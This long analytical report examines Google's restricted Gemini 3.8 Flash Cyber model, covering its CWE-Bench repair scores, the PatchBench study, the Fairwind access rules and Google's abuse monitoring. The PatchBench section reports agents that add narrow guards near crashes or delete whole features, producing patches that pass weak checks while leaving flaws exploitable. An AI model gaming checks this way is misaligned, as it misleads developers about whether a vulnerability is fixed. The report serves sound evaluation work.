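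The cost advantage is hard to interpret because Flash Cyber has no public price. Wiz may have used the general model's introductory rate, which is due to double in January 2027. If the Cyber version's price also doubled and rivals' prices didn't change, an advantage of 2.3 to 5.2 times would fall to 1.15 to 2.6 times. Token use also affects the cost. Google says that 3.8 Flash "works harder" than its predecessor and sometimes uses more tokens, and Zeeb cites an estimate of about 30% more output per task. Wiz's figures might already include the extra tokens, since a sensible test would measure the total bill, but Google doesn't say what the cost covers.

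The third report comes from Google's Cloud Vulnerability Research team, which used the model to find a critical vulnerability in less than two hours. Google says such a discovery usually takes months. It did not identify the flaw, which is reasonable if customers are still at risk, but it also did not say how many other searches found nothing or how much the researchers guided the model. The two-hour result might be one lucky run out of hundreds. In July, the same team credited 3.5 Flash Cyber with finding several serious vulnerabilities in two hours, so the new result does not show progress between the models.

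A fourth story may credit the wrong model. Plumb reported, from a video by Chrome's engineering director, that 3.8 Flash Cyber had discovered a vulnerability that had been in Chrome for 13 years. But the Chrome team wrote in a July post that in early 2026 it had used Gemini in an earlier harness to find a bug more than 13 years old. These may be two different flaws, but if they are the same one, an older model found it.

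### Results from outside Google

Three months after the launch, no outside customer or evaluator seems to have published measurements of Flash Cyber on real code. Independent testers quickly examined the general 3.8 Flash, which anyone can use. Arena.ai, a site that ranks models, placed it 14th for work as an agent and 7th for text, and Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, measured its speed and general ability. None of these tests measured how well the Cyber version finds or repairs flaws.

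The restriction on access partly explains the lack of independent testing, because evaluators can't test a model they can't get. But many organisations can get it. SiliconANGLE lists CrowdStrike and Datadog among the participants, and Zeeb adds Palo Alto Networks. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks are large security companies with the skills to run a careful trial. Google's launch pages have a section for partners' comments, but comments selected by the seller are no substitute for such a trial.

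A few dozen vulnerabilities would be enough for a useful trial. A partner could choose ones it fixed privately after March 2026, which are unlikely to be in the model's training data, and run Flash Cyber and the public 3.8 Flash on the unpatched code in the same harness. It would then count the flaws each model found, the patches the partner's developers were willing to install, and the hours they lost to false alarms.

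## The 47.2% score on CWE-Bench

Google reported in September that Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber scored 47.2% on CWE-Bench, an outside company's test of repair. None of the other results Google published for the model that month came from such a test. Google compared the score with 47.8% for "a leading frontier model", which it did not name.

Collinear AI (2026), an American company, launched the benchmark on the day Google released the model. Its first results included Flash Cyber, so the two companies presumably arranged the test in advance. A score from Collinear is still more independent than the in-house reports from Chrome and Wiz. Collinear has a commercial interest, because it builds evaluations, practice environments and training data for frontier models, and the developers it ranks are likely customers. Low scores on a hard benchmark help it sell training material, but this interest gives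 it no obvious reason to favour Google over Anthropic.

### What the tasks ask

CWE-Bench has 100 tasks covering 54 of the weakness types in MITRE's catalogue. The tasks also cover all ten categories of the 2025 OWASP Top 10, a widely used list of the main security risks in web applications. Many other repair tests are narrower. Vals AI, for example, says its CyberBench focuses on crashes in open-source projects and mostly leaves out web applications and identity systems. The clinic's logout flaw would fit in CWE-Bench but not in a test built on crashes.

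With 100 tasks and 54 types, the benchmark averages fewer than two tasks per type. That is too few to show which types a given model handles badly, though performance surely does vary by type, as Collinear reports. Suppose every type had two tasks and a model had a 47% chance of solving each. It would fail both tasks of a type 28% of the time, so bad luck alone would make it seem unable to repair about 15 of the 54 types.

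Collinear calls the benchmark "held-out", meaning that the tasks are not supposed to be in any model's training data. But Nazneen Rajani, Collinear's chief executive, says frontier models have already learned about both the vulnerabilities and the open-source codebases. The tasks are new in how a weakness appears in the code, and Collinear designed them so that memorizing a published fix isn't enough to solve them.

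Collinear illustrates this with a task about revoking tokens, which the clinic's site failed to do at logout. The public record for the original vulnerability described certain code paths where the program should have revoked a token. Collinear added another path with the same weakness. Three of the four leading agents repaired the documented paths, missed the new one and scored zero.

In the clinic's case, the documented paths might be logging out and changing a password, and the added path might be a receptionist closing a patient's account. An agent that recalled the published fix would correct the first two. To catch the third, it would have to list every event that should end a session and check each one in the code, as a careful developer would.

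Scoring a partial patch as zero is harsh but defensible, because an attacker needs only one open path. *CVE-Bench*, a smaller repair test by Gatti, has the same rule, on the grounds that "a 90%-patched vulnerability is still a vulnerability". But a patch that closes two paths out of three has some value to a developer who reviews and completes the agent's work, though it could do harm if the developer assumes it is complete. The 47.2% score therefore measures how often the agent fully fixes a vulnerability on its own, and may understate how much it helps a good reviewer.

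Collinear's launch release does not specify the harness, the number of attempts, the checks that decide whether a repair counts, or how much the agent knows about the flaw before it starts. It refers readers to the benchmark's website for the methodology. An agent that receives the name of the weakness has an easier job than one that must find the problem unaided. If Collinear ran every model in the same harness, the comparison between models is fairer, but 47.2% may be quite different from what a customer would get through CodeMender.

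### Whether 47.2% differs from 47.8%

One run of 100 tasks can only give a whole-number percentage, since each task counts for 1% of the score. The decimals in Google's figures suggest that someone ran the tasks several times and averaged the results. Five attempts per task would fit exactly, because 236 successes out of 500 make 47.2% and 239 make 47.8%. Four or six could also fit after rounding, but fewer than four could not. The result is still a pass@1 score, because it is the average success rate of single attempts.

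Averaging over several trials is normal for small benchmarks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, a methodology note for an earlier model, says Google does this to reduce variance. If there were five trials here, Flash Cyber and its rival differed by three successes in 500 attempts.

The rival was probably Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model that Collinear ranked first with 47% at its maximum reasoning setting. Google's figure of 47.8% would normally round to 48%, so Collinear may have dropped the decimal, or Google may have used a different set of runs. If Collinear rounded in the usual way, Fable 5 scored below 47.5% and led Flash Cyber by less than 0.3 points.

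Either gap is far too small to rank the two models. The standard error of a score estimates how much it would typically change if Collinear had picked another 100 tasks of the same kind. With one attempt per task, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of tasks, which gives √(0.472 × 0.528/100), or about 5 percentage points. Repeated attempts reduce the luck within each task but not the luck in choosing the tasks, so 5 points is an upper limit. Two standard errors either side of the score gives a range of about 37% to 57%.

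If we care only about these 100 tasks, the choice of tasks adds no uncertainty. The remaining uncertainty is smaller but still exceeds the gap. Collinear reports that 18 of the tasks were not solved by any model, so all of Flash Cyber's successes came from the other 82, where its average success rate was about 58%. With five attempts per task, the score from a repeat of the whole test would have a standard error of up to 2 points. The error could be lower if the model nearly always solves some tasks and nearly always fails others.

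Determining which model is better would take a much larger benchmark. If the two models' results on each task were unrelated, it would take about 55,000 tasks for a gap of 0.6 points to reach twice its standard error. Models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, which reduces the number needed, but even if these two disagreed on only one task in ten, it would take about 11,000. The September scores support Google's claim that Flash Cyber repaired code about as well as the best model then on the leaderboard, but they can't show which of the two was better.

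No single model solved half of the tasks, but together the models solved 82. Some of that total may reflect lucky attempts, though part of it probably comes from differences in what the models can do. A defender using two of them might therefore repair more flaws than with either alone, if someone could tell the good patches from the bad.

The 18 unsolved tasks may be too difficult for the models, or some may have faulty checks that reject a correct repair. Rajani calls the tasks "hard but fair". A score for human developers would help settle the matter, but Collinear's release doesn't include one. If experienced developers solved most of the 18, the tasks would be fair and the models would have a clear weakness.

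### Score against cost

Google puts more weight on cost than on the score. It describes Flash Cyber as on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other tested model beat it on score or cost without doing worse on the other. A model that scores 40% for $3 is off the frontier if another scores 45% for $2. If the other scores 45% for $4, both can be on the frontier, and a buyer has to decide whether five more percentage points are worth another dollar.

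Collinear AI plotted each model's score against the average cost of a rollout, which is one complete attempt at a task. It listed Fable 5, Flash Cyber and GPT-5.6 Sol among the models on the score-cost frontier. This supports Google's statement that Flash Cyber was cheaper than the leader.

The same list probably means that GPT-5.6 Sol cost even less than Flash Cyber. To be on the frontier, Sol had to either cost less than Flash Cyber or score higher, and a higher score would have had to fall in the tiny gap between Flash Cyber's and the leader's. Google's cost advantage therefore holds against Fable 5 but probably not against every large rival.

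Flash Cyber's place on the frontier means more than some because its score was close to the top. A place on the frontier can otherwise mean little, because the cheapest model in any test is always on it, however badly it scores, and a new release can push a model off within weeks.

Google says only that the cost was "significantly lower", and Collinear's release includes no dollar figures. It is also unclear how Collinear priced a model that has no public price. Collinear gives Fable 5's leading score at maximum reasoning but lists all three frontier models at high reasoning. More reasoning normally costs more, so the cost and score comparisons may be based on different runs.

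The saving also depends on which costs the customer counts. In a hypothetical case, an attempt costs $10 with the leading model and $2 with Flash Cyber. Dividing by the success rates gives about $21 and $4 per correct patch, a saving of 80%. If a developer also spends $50 worth of time reviewing each patch, good or bad, the cost per correct patch rises to about $126 and $110, and the saving falls to 12%. In practice, at success rates below 50%, the developer's time may well cost more than the model. Cheap attempts are worth much more to an organisation whose tools can reject most bad patches before a person sees them.

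### Later scores

Models exceeded the September scores within weeks. The table shows the published results, using each publisher's name for the test. The third and fourth groups come from Google DeepMind's page for its Gemini 4 models.

| Test, as named | Model | Score | Publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-bench v0 | Claude Fable 5 | 47% | Collinear AI |
| CWE-Bench | Unnamed leading model | 47.8% | Google |
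| CWE-Bench | Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber | 47.2% | Google |
| CWE-bench | Gemini 4 Carbon | 71.0% | Google DeepMind |
| CWE-bench | Gemini 4 Argon | 68.0% | Google DeepMind |
| CWE-bench | GPT-6 Astra | 68.0% | Google DeepMind |
| CWE-bench | Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.0% | Google DeepMind |
| CWE-bench | Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.0% | Google DeepMind |
| CWE-Bench v2 | Gemini 4 Neon | 70.7% | Google DeepMind |
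| CWE-Bench v2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | Google DeepMind |
| CWE-Bench v2 | GPT-6.2 Sol | 66.0% | Google DeepMind |

Gemini 4 Carbon's score is almost 24 points above Flash Cyber's, too large a gap to attribute to chance. But Google DeepMind does not state which test version, harness or reasoning setting produced the 71%. The number of attempts per task also seems to have changed. All five scores in that group are whole percentages, as they would be after a single run of 100 tasks. If Google had averaged five attempts per task, the odds of getting five whole numbers would be roughly 1 in 3,000. Google may have rounded the scores, but a single run seems more likely. Using a single run makes a score noisier but does not bias it, whereas a different harness or test version could bias it in either direction.

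Carbon is very probably better at these repairs than Flash Cyber, even if the later test was easier. Flash Cyber roughly tied with Fable 5 in September. Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, is presumably at least as good at repair, and Carbon scored 13 points higher than Fable 5.1 in the same table. This comparison depends on Google having run Carbon and Fable 5.1 under equal conditions, and it can't show how much better Carbon is.

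The top four scores in that group are too close to rank. Carbon is four tasks ahead of Opus 5.5, and each score has a standard error of up to about 5 points. Fable 5.1 is far enough behind that the difference is probably real.

The later scores also don't show whether any model has solved one of the 18 tasks that every model failed in September. A model could score 82% by solving only the other 82 tasks, and Carbon is still well below that.

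Google DeepMind does not explain how CWE-Bench v2 differs from the earlier version. It could contain more tasks, different tasks or corrected checks. Claude Opus 5.5 is the only model in both of the later groups, and it scored 67% on one and 67.1% on the other. The two versions were about equally hard for that model, but one model is weak evidence that they are equivalent. The scores of 71.0% and 70.7% therefore do not establish that Neon is slightly worse than Carbon.

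These results matter for the decision to restrict Flash Cyber because any developer can now use Carbon. If the public version repairs code as well as the one Google tested, organisations outside the Fairwind Program have a better repair tool than Flash Cyber was at its launch. Carbon could still refuse more of their requests to search for flaws, and each attempt might cost them more.

Readers who look up these scores may confuse CWE-Bench with CVE-Bench, a name shared by at least three benchmarks. CWE refers to types of weakness, while CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a list of individual known vulnerabilities. Gatti's CVE-Bench covers 20 vulnerabilities in 18 Python projects. *CVE-Bench*, by Wang, Liu and Xiao, presents a repair test built from 509 vulnerabilities. *CVE-Bench v2.0*, by Zhu, Kellermann and Kang, has almost the same title as "CWE-Bench v2", but it tests how well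 agents can exploit flaws in web software rather than repair them, so a high score means successful attacks.

### What a patch test can show

A patch is harder to grade than the discovery of a vulnerability. An input that crashes a program shows that the program has a fault, but a patch that stops the crash may have hidden the flaw, moved it or broken something else. In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) at the University of Maryland tested agents on C and C++ programs to study how often this happens.

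They started with SEC-bench, an older set of 300 repair tasks drawn from public vulnerabilities. Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, passed 97.3% of them with GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers suspected that the score was so high partly because models had memorized the developers' patches, and partly because the check ran only the one input known to cause the crash.

To look for memorised patches, the researchers scored how similar each agent's patch was to the developers' patch. The score gives 60% of the weight to the changed code, with extra credit for matching keywords, and 40% to the structure and data flow of the surrounding code. It ignores comments and the wording of messages, which an agent could easily vary. The researchers counted a patch as memorised if it scored above 0.75 out of 1. About 25% of the agents' patches passed that threshold, compared with 11% when the same models worked without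 a harness and saw only the code around the flaw.

The 25% calls for some caution, because if a flaw has one natural repair, such as adding a check on the length of an input, a competent agent may write the same patch as the developers without having seen theirs. Shen and colleagues think a harness helps the model recall old patches by giving it more context, but more context would also help it work out the correct repair. The researchers accept that they can't trace a patch to the training data of a commercial model.

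The evidence for weak checks is stronger. In one SEC-bench task, part of the Ruby interpreter mruby prepared a function's inputs incorrectly, and another part crashed when it read them. The developers corrected the preparation, while the agent added a check where the crash occurred. The agent's check stopped the reported crash, but similar operations still crashed, and some inputs now gave wrong results without an error. At the clinic, this would be like refusing old tokens on the appointments page but accepting them everywhere else.

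In 92 of the 300 tasks, the developers had fixed code outside the functions listed in the crash report. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol still changed a function from the crash report in 64% of those cases.

Shen and colleagues therefore built PatchBench, which has 213 tasks from 32 projects. They chose flaws whose cause lay outside the crash report, moved each into the newest version of the project that could hold it, and rewrote the surrounding code so that the old patch no longer fitted. On these tasks the share of memorised patches fell almost to zero. Collinear's added token path serves a similar purpose, since in both cases the agent knows the kind of flaw but can't copy the answer.

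The checks are also much stricter. The researchers used fuzzing to generate many inputs, some that trigger the same flaw and some that are harmless. A patch must stop every crash caused by the inputs that trigger the flaw. On the harmless inputs, it must cause no new memory errors and produce the same output as a reference patch the researchers prepared by hand. It must also pass the project's own tests.

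On average across the 11 agents, 83.1% of patches stopped the original crash, but only 45.3% passed everything. The table gives results for eight of the agents.

| Harness and model | Stopped the original crash | Passed all checks |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands, Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 47.9% |
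| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 44.1% |
| Buttercup, GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.3% | 42.7% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 42.3% |
| RoboDuck, GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.5% | 29.6% |

Any repair score based on one known input deserves little trust, because such a weak check can inflate models' scores and rank them in the wrong order. GPT-5, for example, stopped far more of the original crashes than Gemini 3.5 Flash, the general model behind Google's July security model, but produced slightly fewer correct repairs.

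The harness made an even larger difference. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 59.2% of the tasks in Codex but 29.6% in RoboDuck, although RoboDuck's makers had designed it specifically to repair vulnerabilities and had entered it in a US government competition. Many of the failures in RoboDuck occurred because the framework let a run end early when a patch did not apply or the model's confidence was low. The difference of about 30 points is larger than the gap between Flash Cyber and Gemini 4 Carbon, which makes the missing details about CWE-Bench's harness very important.

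The researchers raised the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task for three agents, but this helped little. The best agent's score rose from 59.2% to 61.5%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's rose from 44.1% to 46.4%. These tests used longer runs, whereas Google recommends many separate runs for finding flaws. Still, the results suggest that a cheap model can't always make up for weaker repairs by working longer. Sixty-seven of the 213 tasks went unsolved by all 11 agents.

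In 81 cases, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol stopped the original crash but failed the stricter checks. The most common reason, in 41 of them, was that it had added a narrow guard close to the crash. Other agents sometimes took more drastic shortcuts. Buttercup, for example, stopped a crash in nDPI, a program that analyses network traffic, by deleting a whole block of code that read details of encrypted connections, removing that feature along with the flaw.

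Ordinary tests may miss such damage. Shen and colleagues found that scores rose by 8.1 points on average when they stopped comparing the programs' output. They examined the 18 Codex patches that had failed only this comparison and judged all of them wrong. About 7% of the Codex patches that passed every check still left part of the underlying flaw in place.

Endor Labs, which sells software security products, found a larger problem with tests that check only whether a program still works. Of 156 patches by Claude Fable 5.1 that passed every functional test, only 67 also passed the security tests. The other 89 (57%) left the flaw exploitable. Endor Labs has a commercial interest in such findings, but its results agree with the Maryland results.

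Some security tests in Endor Labs' benchmark reject valid repairs because they require implementation details that a developer would be very unlikely to guess. In a separate post on Fable 5.1, Endor Labs explained that it excludes tasks with such tests from the score but keeps them to detect memorized patches. An agent that passes one has quite possibly remembered the original patch, so the company inspects how the agent reached its answer.

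Either kind of error could affect the 47.2%. If five of CWE-Bench's 18 unsolved tasks had faulty checks, a fair score for Flash Cyber would be 47.2 out of 95, or just under 50%. If 7% of Flash Cyber's accepted patches were incomplete, as with Codex in PatchBench, the score would fall to about 44%. Good checks for web flaws are especially laborious to write, because most of these flaws cause no crash that a tool could detect automatically. Someone has to decide for each task which actions the repaired program should refuse and which it should still allow. The token example is encouraging because Collinear's check caught three incomplete repairs that covered everything in the public record.

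## Who may use the model, and under what rules

Google restricts access to Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber but admits private companies as well as governments. Flynn names three groups that get access first: governments and national cyber authorities, operators of critical infrastructure such as healthcare and energy, and "core technology platforms", whose software millions of people depend on. Google's launch announcement refers to software maintainers instead of technology platforms.

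### Where "government-only" came from

The Next Web's headline left out the "trusted testers" mentioned in the article, but the confusion probably started with Google's wording. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) announced that the earlier model would be "exclusively available to governments and trusted partners", and Flynn used nearly the same phrase in September. The term "trusted partner" could cover almost anyone, so a headline writer short of space would naturally keep only the word "governments".

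Other outlets shortened the list differently. Tech2 presented the Fairwind Program as a way to help the government deal with AI attacks, while 9to5Google (2026) mentioned only trusted testers. The day after the launch, *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) gave a fuller list of governments, infrastructure operators and organisations that maintain widely used software.

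Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list Flash Cyber as generally available from 16 September "behind an allowlist", meaning only to approved customers. Google uses "generally available" for products that are ready for production use. Fairwind partners can therefore use the model in their everyday work, so calling them "testers" is also misleading.

The headline is partly true. Google's lists put governments first, Flynn gives national security as one of the program's purposes, and individuals cannot subscribe to the model. But the headline could mislead a private power company into thinking it had no reason to apply.

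Google reports more than 650 partners, but the number with access to Flash Cyber could be well below that, because Google DeepMind says that "a set of" Fairwind partners get the cyber models. The July pilot was meant for only "a small set", so Google may have recruited very quickly, or it may be counting more than the model's users.

### From application to first scan

An organisation applies by contacting its Google Cloud account team. Google DeepMind directs organisations that aren't customers yet to Google Cloud's sign-up instructions. It promises to respond to eligible applicants "as soon as we can" but doesn't say whether rejected applicants get an answer.

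Google then checks the organisation's security history and ethical record, but doesn't say what would disqualify an applicant. A past data breach might count against a hospital, for example, but rejecting every applicant that has had one would shut out some of the organisations that most need help. A government agency's ethical record is harder to judge if much of its work is secret.

Partners may use the model only for defence and academic research. For instance, a bank could simulate an attack on its own payment system, but not on a competitor's.

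Organizations with access to the model may let only their internal cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing teams use it. A developer who maintains a bank's app could install a patch that the model wrote, but couldn't run the model without also belonging to one of those teams.

Partners must also use phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in. A fake website can trick someone into entering a second factor such as a texted code, but a hardware security key checks the website's address and won't respond to a fake one.

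The partner must track which employees have access and how they use the model, and may not share, redistribute or sell access. These rules probably stop a security company from giving its clients a login. Google DeepMind doesn't say whether the security company could scan a client's code itself and hand over the results.

After approving a partner, Google opens the model to the partner's cloud project, the unit it uses to group a customer's services and bills. According to Google Cloud's *CodeMender overview*, CodeMender still uses the public 3.8 Flash by default, and users have to select Flash Cyber by name. A newly admitted team that missed this step could run its scans on the public model without realising it.

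### What Google enforces and what partners promise

Google enforces admission directly by blocking customers that aren't on the allowlist. Compliance with most of the other rules depends on the partner's honesty and competence.

| Rule | What Google can do | What depends on the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted organisations only | Check applicants and control the allowlist | Giving accurate information |
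| Defence and research only | Scan requests for signs of abuse | Keeping to permitted work |
| Security teams only | Limit access to approved projects | Choosing the right employees and removing those who leave |
| Phishing-resistant login | Make it a condition of access | Setting it up for every user |
| Tracking of employees' use | Make it a condition of access | Keeping the records and reading them |
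| No sharing or resale | Suspend a partner it catches | Keeping outsiders away from the model |

How much Google monitors use of the model is unclear. Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* describes the company's standard process for AI services, which starts with automated classifiers that look for suspicious activity. If they flag something, Google may log the customer's prompts for up to 90 days, and authorised employees may read them and ask the customer for an explanation. Customers can lose access for serious or repeated abuse.

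Customers who have a separate contract with Google, called a Google Cloud Master Agreement, are exempt from this logging by default. Governments, banks and large hospital groups are probably more likely than small businesses to have one, so the standard process may apply least to the kinds of organisation Google admits to Fairwind.

Google has stricter terms for what it calls Google Frontier Models. Under these terms, it may log all prompts and responses for up to 30 days, but the logs stay in the customer's own environment, and customers with a Master Agreement are still exempt from human review. The only model that Google Cloud lists under these terms is Gemini 4 Argon Cyber Permissive, a later security model. The list may be out of date, since the release notes place other Gemini 4 models under the same terms, but neither document places Flash Cyber under them. Fairwind partners' contracts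 could add monitoring that Google hasn't described publicly.

CodeMender's privacy rules limit supervision further. Google Cloud says none of its engineers can read customer data in the live service. A hospital would welcome this promise and the seven-day limit on session data, but both make it harder for Google to investigate a partner it suspects of misuse. Google doesn't explain how the ban on human access fits with the employee review described in its general abuse policy.

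The partner's own records may therefore matter more than Google's. Since 30 October, Google Cloud customers have been able to log every request made to a Gemini model through its standard interfaces. The logs include the model's name and the number of tokens, but not the prompts or responses. They could show that someone ran an unusually long session at 3 a.m., but not whether that person was examining the hospital's website or someone else's.

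### A hospital network applies

A hypothetical network of eight hospitals has a five-person security team and a patient website that its own developers wrote, and it already stores data on Google Cloud. The head of security asks the account team for access to Flash Cyber, and Google checks the hospital network and admits it.

The network sets up a separate cloud project for the model, gives each of the five a security key and starts a register of who uses the model and why. One of them copies the website's code into a workspace, selects Flash Cyber and starts a scan. CodeMender reports the same logout flaw as in the clinic example, confirms it on a private copy of the site and drafts a patch. The website's developers review the patch, test it and install it that evening.

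The network also uses a patient records system bought from another company. CodeMender works from source code, which the network doesn't have for this system. Fairwind's rules allow reverse engineering for defence, so the team could look for flaws in the finished program, but it would still need the seller to fix them. Flash Cyber therefore helps most with software the network wrote itself or can change, which may be a small part of what a hospital runs.

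If an outside contractor who watches the network's systems at night asks for a login, the network has to refuse because the contractor isn't part of its internal team. A small hospital that outsources all its security would have no one to give access to, so it might be unable to use Flash Cyber even if Google considered it eligible.

Six months later, one of the five moves to the billing department. The network should close that person's access the same day. If it doesn't, Google may never find out, because the requests would still come from an approved project and account.

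### How long the head start lasts

Google gave defenders a short head start. On 13 October, it opened Gemini 4 Argon to the public, six weeks after announcing Flash Cyber and 27 days after making Flash Cyber generally available to approved customers. Argon also scored well above Flash Cyber on CWE-Bench, though the test conditions may have differed.

Four to six weeks may be too little for an organisation with many flaws. Suppose the hospital network got access on 16 September, found 60 flaws that day and could review and install two patches every working day. By 13 October, after 19 working days, it would have fixed 38 of the 60 flaws, while an organisation still waiting for Google's answer would have fixed none.

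Google doesn't always give its partners earlier access than the public. It released Gemini 4 Neon to the public on 18 November and released the cyber version five days later. In September, the general 3.8 Flash, which shares a core with Flash Cyber, was also open to everyone from the first day.

Fairwind partners' more lasting advantage is permission to do work that the public models block. According to Google Cloud, the public versions of Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon may refuse requests to generate an exploit or verify a vulnerability. If that happens in CodeMender, the agent automatically retries with Flash Cyber for customers who have access to it and with the ordinary 3.8 Flash for everyone else. Fairwind partners keep this advantage for as long as the public models block this work, which could be much longer than six weeks.

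Google's restrictions cover only its own models, so attackers may find what they need elsewhere. TechRepublic notes that Google documented an AI-assisted exploit for a zero-day, a flaw with no patch yet, in May 2026, so at least one attacker was using AI this way before Google's pilot began in July. Defenders' head start probably helps against attackers who rely on Gemini, but it helps much less against those with another capable model.

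### Who is left out, and what they can use instead

Google says it admits software maintainers, but the rules suit large organisations better than volunteers. Someone who maintains a small open-source library alone has no internal security team, no Google account manager and perhaps no security history to check. Flynn also describes the technology platforms as serving "millions of downstream users", which suggests well-known projects. A small library can also have millions of users if a popular program includes it, but its maintainer would have to persuade Google of this.

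Countries without a relationship with Google have a similar problem. A government that keeps its code off American cloud services would have to relax that policy to take part, because CodeMender sends parts of the code to Google's servers. Google Cloud describes CodeMender as "globally available", but this refers to where the service runs, not which governments Google would accept for Flash Cyber. Google has published no list of eligible or excluded countries, though Telecompaper reported that it had offered Japanese agencies a later model.

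The alternative Flynn points to, CodeMender with public models, gives outsiders much of the same harness. By default it covers the most common programming languages, including C, Java, Python and PHP. Google has also improved the harness for everyone since September. It released an update in October that reduced false alarms, then made a slower, file-by-file scan the default on 21 October.

People without access to the model are most disadvantaged at the verification step, when CodeMender tries to exploit a suspected flaw to prove that it is real. Google Cloud advises that this step "works best with a cyber model". A maintainer whose model refuses to run the test has to confirm the flaw by hand or treat the report as unproven. Unproven reports take up developers' time, so the restriction could hurt a small project more than the difference in benchmark scores suggests.

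Cost may be a smaller obstacle. Constellation Research's *Google Cloud launches AI cybersecurity agent CodeMender* reported in July that Google would charge by the token once the preview ended. An example session in Google's documentation, with 40,000 input tokens and 12,000 output tokens, would cost about 8 cents at the public model's introductory price, or roughly 10 cents if Google also bills for the model's internal reasoning. A full scan of a large project would use many times more tokens, and CodeMender's own prices may differ.

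It is less clear whether outsiders may use the results in production. The July preview terms prohibited this, and Google's release notes still labelled support for new models in CodeMender as a preview in late November, so maintainers should check the current terms before relying on the tool.

Google also funds help for some excluded organisations. Flynn says Google.org, the company's charitable arm, has given $36 million to 35 cyber clinics, which provide free help to more than 1,250 American hospitals, school districts and municipal utilities. That is less than $29,000 for each organisation helped. The money could pay for fixing weak passwords and old software, but it doesn't replace access to the model, and the clinics he describes serve only the United States.

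### Criticism of selective access

In his Polish iMagazine column *Google bawi się w Departament Stanu* ("Google plays at being the State Department", 2026), Dariusz Hałas objects that a technology company is deciding which governments and businesses deserve a powerful tool, and that the public can't see who the 650 partners are. He also argues that states are giving Google access to their infrastructure because they have no real alternative.

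Hałas compares the program with Pegasus, spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group said it sold only to vetted governments for use against terrorists and criminals. Governments then used it against journalists, lawyers and opposition politicians, including in Poland. The comparison is unfair in one respect, since Pegasus was built to break into phones and Google built Flash Cyber mainly to repair code. But it shows a real weakness in vetting. A company can check a government's record when it applies, but the government may later change, and the agency that holds the login may also conduct espionage. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, for example, is part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency.

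Google's published rules limit partners to defensive and research work, but they don't mention any duty to report a newly found flaw to the software's maker. An agency could find a serious flaw in a widely used program during permitted research, protect its own systems and keep the flaw secret for later use. Google's contracts may forbid this, but if they do, Google could easily say so publicly.

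iMagazine is less convincing on hospitals. Hałas imagines an IT worker who normally resets passwords and fixes printers suddenly receiving a model that can patch the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. He concludes that Google would have to run the system itself and would gain deep, automated access to the hospital. Small hospitals do lack specialists, but Fairwind's rules require an internal security team, and Flynn describes the cyber clinics as a separate charity scheme, not as operators of Flash Cyber. CodeMender also doesn't upload the whole codebase to Google, and the hospital's own developers would still have to approve each patch.

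His worry about dependence is better supported. Google hosts the model, sets the price and decides when to withdraw it. It scheduled Gemini 3.6 Flash to retire from CodeMender on 19 November, four months after the model's launch. Gerstenhaber and Viernickel promised in July that CodeMender would support other companies' models later in the year, which would make it easier to switch from Gemini. As of 23 November, Google had announced only Gemini models for CodeMender in its release notes.

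A state that lost access to Flash Cyber could no longer scan new code with it, but its services would keep running and it would keep every patch it had already installed. It would depend on Google less than a state that stored a national database on Google's servers, though its dependence would grow if it cut its own security staff because the model did their work.

Google says it will respond to concerns about selective access by adapting the program and admitting more partners. Flynn writes that the company will work with industry, governments and "open-weight community leaders", people from the projects that publish AI models for anyone to download. He describes the aim as balancing open access and security. Admitting more partners responds to the complaint that too few organisations have the model, but it doesn't settle who should choose them, and Google has to trust each new one.

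### What Google has not made public

Outsiders would need several facts to judge how well the program works:

- **Governments:** The Next Web noted at the launch that Google did not say which governments have access. Google also hasn't said how many of the 650 partners are public bodies.
- **Refusals:** Google has published no number of applicants or rejections, and no typical waiting time. If it rejects almost nobody, the background check may be a formality.
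- **Monitoring:** Google hasn't reported how many suspicious requests its classifiers flag among Fairwind partners, how often an employee investigates or what the investigations find.
- **Withdrawals:** Google hasn't said whether it has ever suspended or removed a partner.
- **Terms:** Google has summarised the rules but hasn't published the full agreement, so it is unclear whether it can inspect a partner's records of employee use.

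Google has good reasons to keep some of this private. A list of partners could tell attackers which organisations are searching their code for flaws, and a government might not want others to know which tools it uses. But yearly totals for applications, refusals, investigations and suspensions would not identify anyone. Without them, a report that Google had never removed a partner could mean either that every partner had followed the rules or that Google had not detected the ones that broke them.

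## What Google's safety documents say, and leave out

If someone got around Google's access rules, the harm would depend on what Flash Cyber could help an attacker do. Google publishes safety documents that help outsiders judge this kind of danger, but the September documents cover the general Gemini 3.8 Flash, not the Cyber version.

### What the looser safeguards change

Google restricts access to Flash Cyber because the model has "a more permissive set of mitigations for cybersecurity" than the general 3.8 Flash, whose safeguards also cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The wording suggests that the other safeguards are unchanged, so Flash Cyber would presumably still refuse to help make a nerve agent.

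Google doesn't list the requests that the general model refuses and Flash Cyber accepts. They probably include requests to write an exploit or confirm a flaw, which some later public models may also refuse. At the clinic, the general model might decline to send the old login token to the private copy of the site, while Flash Cyber should send it and report the response.

Google's safety policy counts user verification and monitoring as safeguards, alongside training a model to refuse. By that definition, Google has replaced some of Flash Cyber's refusals with another safeguard, checks on the customer. A refusal can stop a harmful request from anyone, but vetting an organisation does little against a dishonest employee or a stolen account.

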